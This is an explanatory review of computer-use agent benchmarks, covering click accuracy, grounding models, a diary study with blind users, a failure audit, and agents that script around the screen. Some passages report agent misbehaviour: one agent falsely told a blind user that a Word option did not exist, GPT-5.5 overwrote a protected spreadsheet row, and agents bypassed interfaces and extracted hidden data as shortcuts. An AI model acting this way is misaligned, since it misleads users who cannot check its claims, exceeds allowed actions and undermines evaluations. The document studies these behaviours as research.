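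The percentages exaggerate how many separate mistakes M3 made, because clicking beside the same button 20 times counts as 20 clicks without progress. M3 spent an average of 64 steps on each feasible subgoal it failed to achieve, compared with eight for GPT-5.6 Sol. It had also scored 75.2% on the original OSWorld, which it could hardly have done with clicks this inaccurate. Unfamiliar desktops may have contributed, because M3 completed only 10% of the tasks that used unusual versions of Linux. But it completed just 40% of the tasks that mainly tested less common applications, so a fault in converting its coordinates is also worth ruling out.

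Accurate clicks didn't guarantee success. The share of clicks that made progress was twice as high for Qwen 3.8 27B as for Kimi K3, but Qwen completed fewer tasks. A click can also hit its target without making progress if the agent has chosen the wrong menu.

The judge was less reliable about progress than about completion. It agreed with people 94.1% of the time on whether an agent had achieved a subgoal, almost as often as two people agreed with each other (95.6%). Its average F1 score for judging whether a step made progress was 74.7, compared with 94.1 for people. The large gap between M3 and Opus is probably real, but a difference of a few points may not be.

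OSWorld-Pro also allows a better test of compounding, because failing one subgoal can block later ones. If a task has nine subgoals, Opus 4.8's success rate of 77.7% implies that it achieved each subgoal it reached about 97% of the time. It would then achieve 87% of all subgoals, which matches the reported 86.7%. The same calculation gives 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it actually achieved 93.1%. Sol's failures must have come late in the task, or it achieved some later subgoals after missing an earlier one.

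### What better grounding bought in 2025

Researchers can test whether clicking causes an agent's failures by improving only the clicking. Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*. They used GPT-4o to plan and JEDI, a pair of GUI-specialised models they trained on four million synthetic examples, to locate screen elements.

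Poor clicking caused many of GPT-4o's failures. Alone, GPT-4o completed 5.0% of the original OSWorld tasks. When the seven-billion-parameter version of JEDI chose where to click, GPT-4o completed 22.7% with a limit of 15 steps and 27.0% with a limit of 100. On a Windows benchmark, adding JEDI raised success from 9.4% to as much as 33.7%.

The later conference version by Xie and colleagues reports a larger gain on OSWorld, from 23% to 51%. The higher starting point suggests a stronger planner. If the planner was the main change, replacing it raised the combined agent's score by 24 points, about as much as adding JEDI had raised GPT-4o's. That would mean neither planning nor grounding was the only bottleneck.

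JEDI still missed many targets, so the planner didn't cause all of the failures that remained. It scored 54.1% on OSWorld-G, a 564-item grounding test by the same researchers. Some of those misses came from unfamiliarity with the software. Models generally did better when the researchers replaced instructions such as "Open the filter function for search settings" with descriptions of the target, in this case a funnel icon beside the search settings bar. With these descriptions, JEDI performed about as well as the much larger UI-TARS-72B.

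JEDI also did worst in Jandial and colleagues' test of varied descriptions, missing 77% of the time. It still helped GPT-4o a lot, which suggests that the planner usually described targets by their most obvious features. A grounding test full of unusual descriptions can therefore exaggerate how often an agent will miss in actual use.

JEDI was little help when the planner asked for something that wasn't on the screen. It refused only four of the 54 impossible requests in OSWorld-G, even though the researchers had added 2.6 million examples of such requests to its training by pairing instructions with unrelated screenshots. An unrelated screenshot may be too easy an example to teach a model to notice that one icon is missing from an otherwise plausible screen.

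In OSWorld-Pro, 92.5% of Claude Opus 4.8's clicks made progress, so it has much less to gain from a separate locator than GPT-4o had.

### Everyday commands from blind users

*Are We There Yet?* (Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,258 commands that eight blind people gave an agent during three weeks of ordinary computer use, whereas benchmark tasks are chosen by researchers. The participants used 12 Windows applications, mostly Microsoft Office programs, through an interface that works with screen readers. Many commands were short, such as "insert a table 15 by 15".

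The agent ran on GPT-5 and completed 52.5% of the commands. It partly completed another 34%, getting through 68% of the necessary steps on average before it failed. In later runs of the same commands, Claude Sonnet completed 48.5%, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use 43.9%, UI-TARS 39.8% and Qwen3-VL 37.9%.

Four annotators recorded what went wrong in GPT-5's 597 incomplete attempts. One attempt could have several causes.

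| What went wrong | Share of incomplete attempts (%) |
|---|---|
| Grounding: the action didn't fit what was on the screen | 24.6 |
| The agent didn't find a control behind a menu or dialog | 21.4 |
| It followed a familiar procedure that didn't apply | 17.1 |
| It dropped part of the request | 14.9 |
| It stopped too early or didn't stop | 12.7 |
| It chose a common option instead of the requested one | 11.4 |
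| It lost track of earlier context | 10.2 |
| It failed to coordinate two applications | 7.4 |
| It got a formula, range or other exact detail wrong | 5.9 |

The researchers counted dropped requests and stopping errors only among partly completed commands, so those two shares may be too low.

If GPT-5 had made no grounding errors and every affected attempt had then succeeded, its success rate would have risen from 52.5% to 64%. The real gain would be smaller because some of those attempts had other problems too. Most of the incomplete attempts involved no grounding errors.

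Grounding also has a wider meaning here than elsewhere. The agent received a structured description of the interface along with each screenshot, so it didn't have to find every control from pixels. Its grounding errors included inventing controls and looking for real ones in the wrong place. When a user asked to password-protect a document, for example, the agent looked for the command under Word's Home tab instead of the Review tab. Reading the screenshot more accurately would not necessarily have helped, because the agent was wrong about where Word puts the command.

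Hidden controls caused almost as many failures. The agent could choose narrow margins from a visible menu but failed to set custom margins, which required opening a dialog. In one case, it told the user that Word had no such option, a claim that a blind user can't easily check against the screen.

The success rate covers only the tasks that participants were willing to give the agent. Some avoided banking, passwords and personal documents, and some stopped trying certain kinds of task after repeated failures. The rate could be lower across all the tasks they might have wanted done.

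### Auditing 150 recorded failures

The scoring program can be wrong too. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two models from different companies judged every attempt, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those the models disagreed on.

Of the verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong. Given the sample size, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 22%. In 16 cases, the agent had completed the task in a way that the checker didn't accept. In the other seven, the task was impossible. For instance, one OSWorld task asked the agent to display the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery.

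Such faults matter more as agents improve. If they make every agent fail 3% of a benchmark's tasks, they account for 5% of the failures of an agent that fails 60% of tasks, but 30% of the failures of one that fails 10%. The few remaining failures on OSWorld-Verified may therefore be less informative about the agents than earlier failures were.

After setting aside five unclear cases, Dong and colleagues assigned each of the 122 real failures to the earliest error that made the attempt fail.

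| Cause | Failures | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated an action that changed nothing | 36 | 29.5 |
| Kept returning to the same failed plan | 20 | 16.4 |
| Violated a requirement of the task | 18 | 14.8 |
| Clicked the wrong place or control | 9 | 7.4 |
| Stopped too early | 8 | 6.6 |
| Made an invalid request to a tool | 6 | 4.9 |
| Relied on a feature that didn't exist | 5 | 4.1 |
| Skipped or misjudged a check | 4 | 3.3 |
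| Lost information from an earlier step | 2 | 1.6 |
| Other or ambiguous | 14 | 11.5 |

Planning errors account for 35.2% of the failures, checking errors for 39.3%, and execution errors, which include wrong clicks, for 13.9%. But the most common cause, repeating an action that has no effect, is partly a failure to understand the screen. In one attempt, an agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results", without noticing that the screenshots were the same.

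Some of these repetitions may have begun with a missed click. Dong and colleagues count repetition as a checking error when the agent had a workable plan but didn't notice that its action had no effect, which could include repeatedly clicking beside a button. If all 36 cases had begun this way, wrong clicks would have contributed to 37% of the failures instead of 7%. The true figure is probably much closer to 7%, because in cases like "ALL RESULTS" the agent seems to have hit its target.

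The exact shares are uncertain for other reasons. The two models' labels for causes agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.41). Most of the web attempts came from a collection published in 2025, so current agents may fail in other ways. The audit also covered only recorded failures, so it can't show how often benchmarks count a failed attempt as a success.

The audit and the diary study both attribute most failures to causes other than grounding, but their figures for grounding differ widely, at 7.4% and 24.6% respectively. Much of the gap could come from how they counted. Dong and colleagues chose one decisive error per attempt, while Kodandaram and colleagues recorded every error they found and included invented controls.

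### Agents that use code instead of the screen

An agent can add a row to a spreadsheet by opening the program, finding the first empty row and typing, or by writing a short script that edits the file directly. Success with the script shows little about whether the agent can read a spreadsheet on the screen.

In OSWorld 2.0, GPT-5.5 devoted 78% of its activity to code, files and direct requests to programs. Opus 4.7 split its activity more evenly, with about 37% for this kind of work and 37% for the graphical interface. A script can place a shape at exact coordinates without the model judging its position by eye, so GPT-5.5's higher score on visual-spatial workflows may reflect better vision, better code or both.

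Failures are equally hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 and Opus both failed the purchasing workflow for reasons other than clicking the wrong cell. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. Opus used the program's on-screen interface and kept the spreadsheet intact, but it missed an approval for one purchase.

Agents also bypass the visible interface when they get stuck. Across 216 attempts by the two models, they bypassed it in about 33% of tasks and extracted hidden data from applications in about 14%. The "handled" label includes workarounds that suit the task, and "untested" includes shortcuts that avoid the difficulty, so neither label alone shows whether the agent could have done the work by looking at the screen.

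The limit on steps can also favour agents that write code, because one script can replace dozens of clicks. With a limit of 150 steps, GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% of the workflows and Opus 4.7 completed 4.6%. With 500 steps, GPT-5.5 stayed at 13.0%, while Opus, still taking one action at a time, reached 13.9%. In the partial scores on Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026), the higher limit raised Opus from 20.3% to 49.1%, but GPT-5.5 only from 46.7% to 49.5%. Many of Opus's failures at 150 steps came from running out of steps, as with the timeouts on MemGUI-Bench.

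Running the same model on the same workflows with and without code would separate its ability to operate the screen from its ability to write code. OSWorld-Verified records which agents could act through code. Snorkel's leaderboard for OSWorld 2.0 lists each model's reasoning effort and whether it batched its actions, but not how much of the work it did through the screen.
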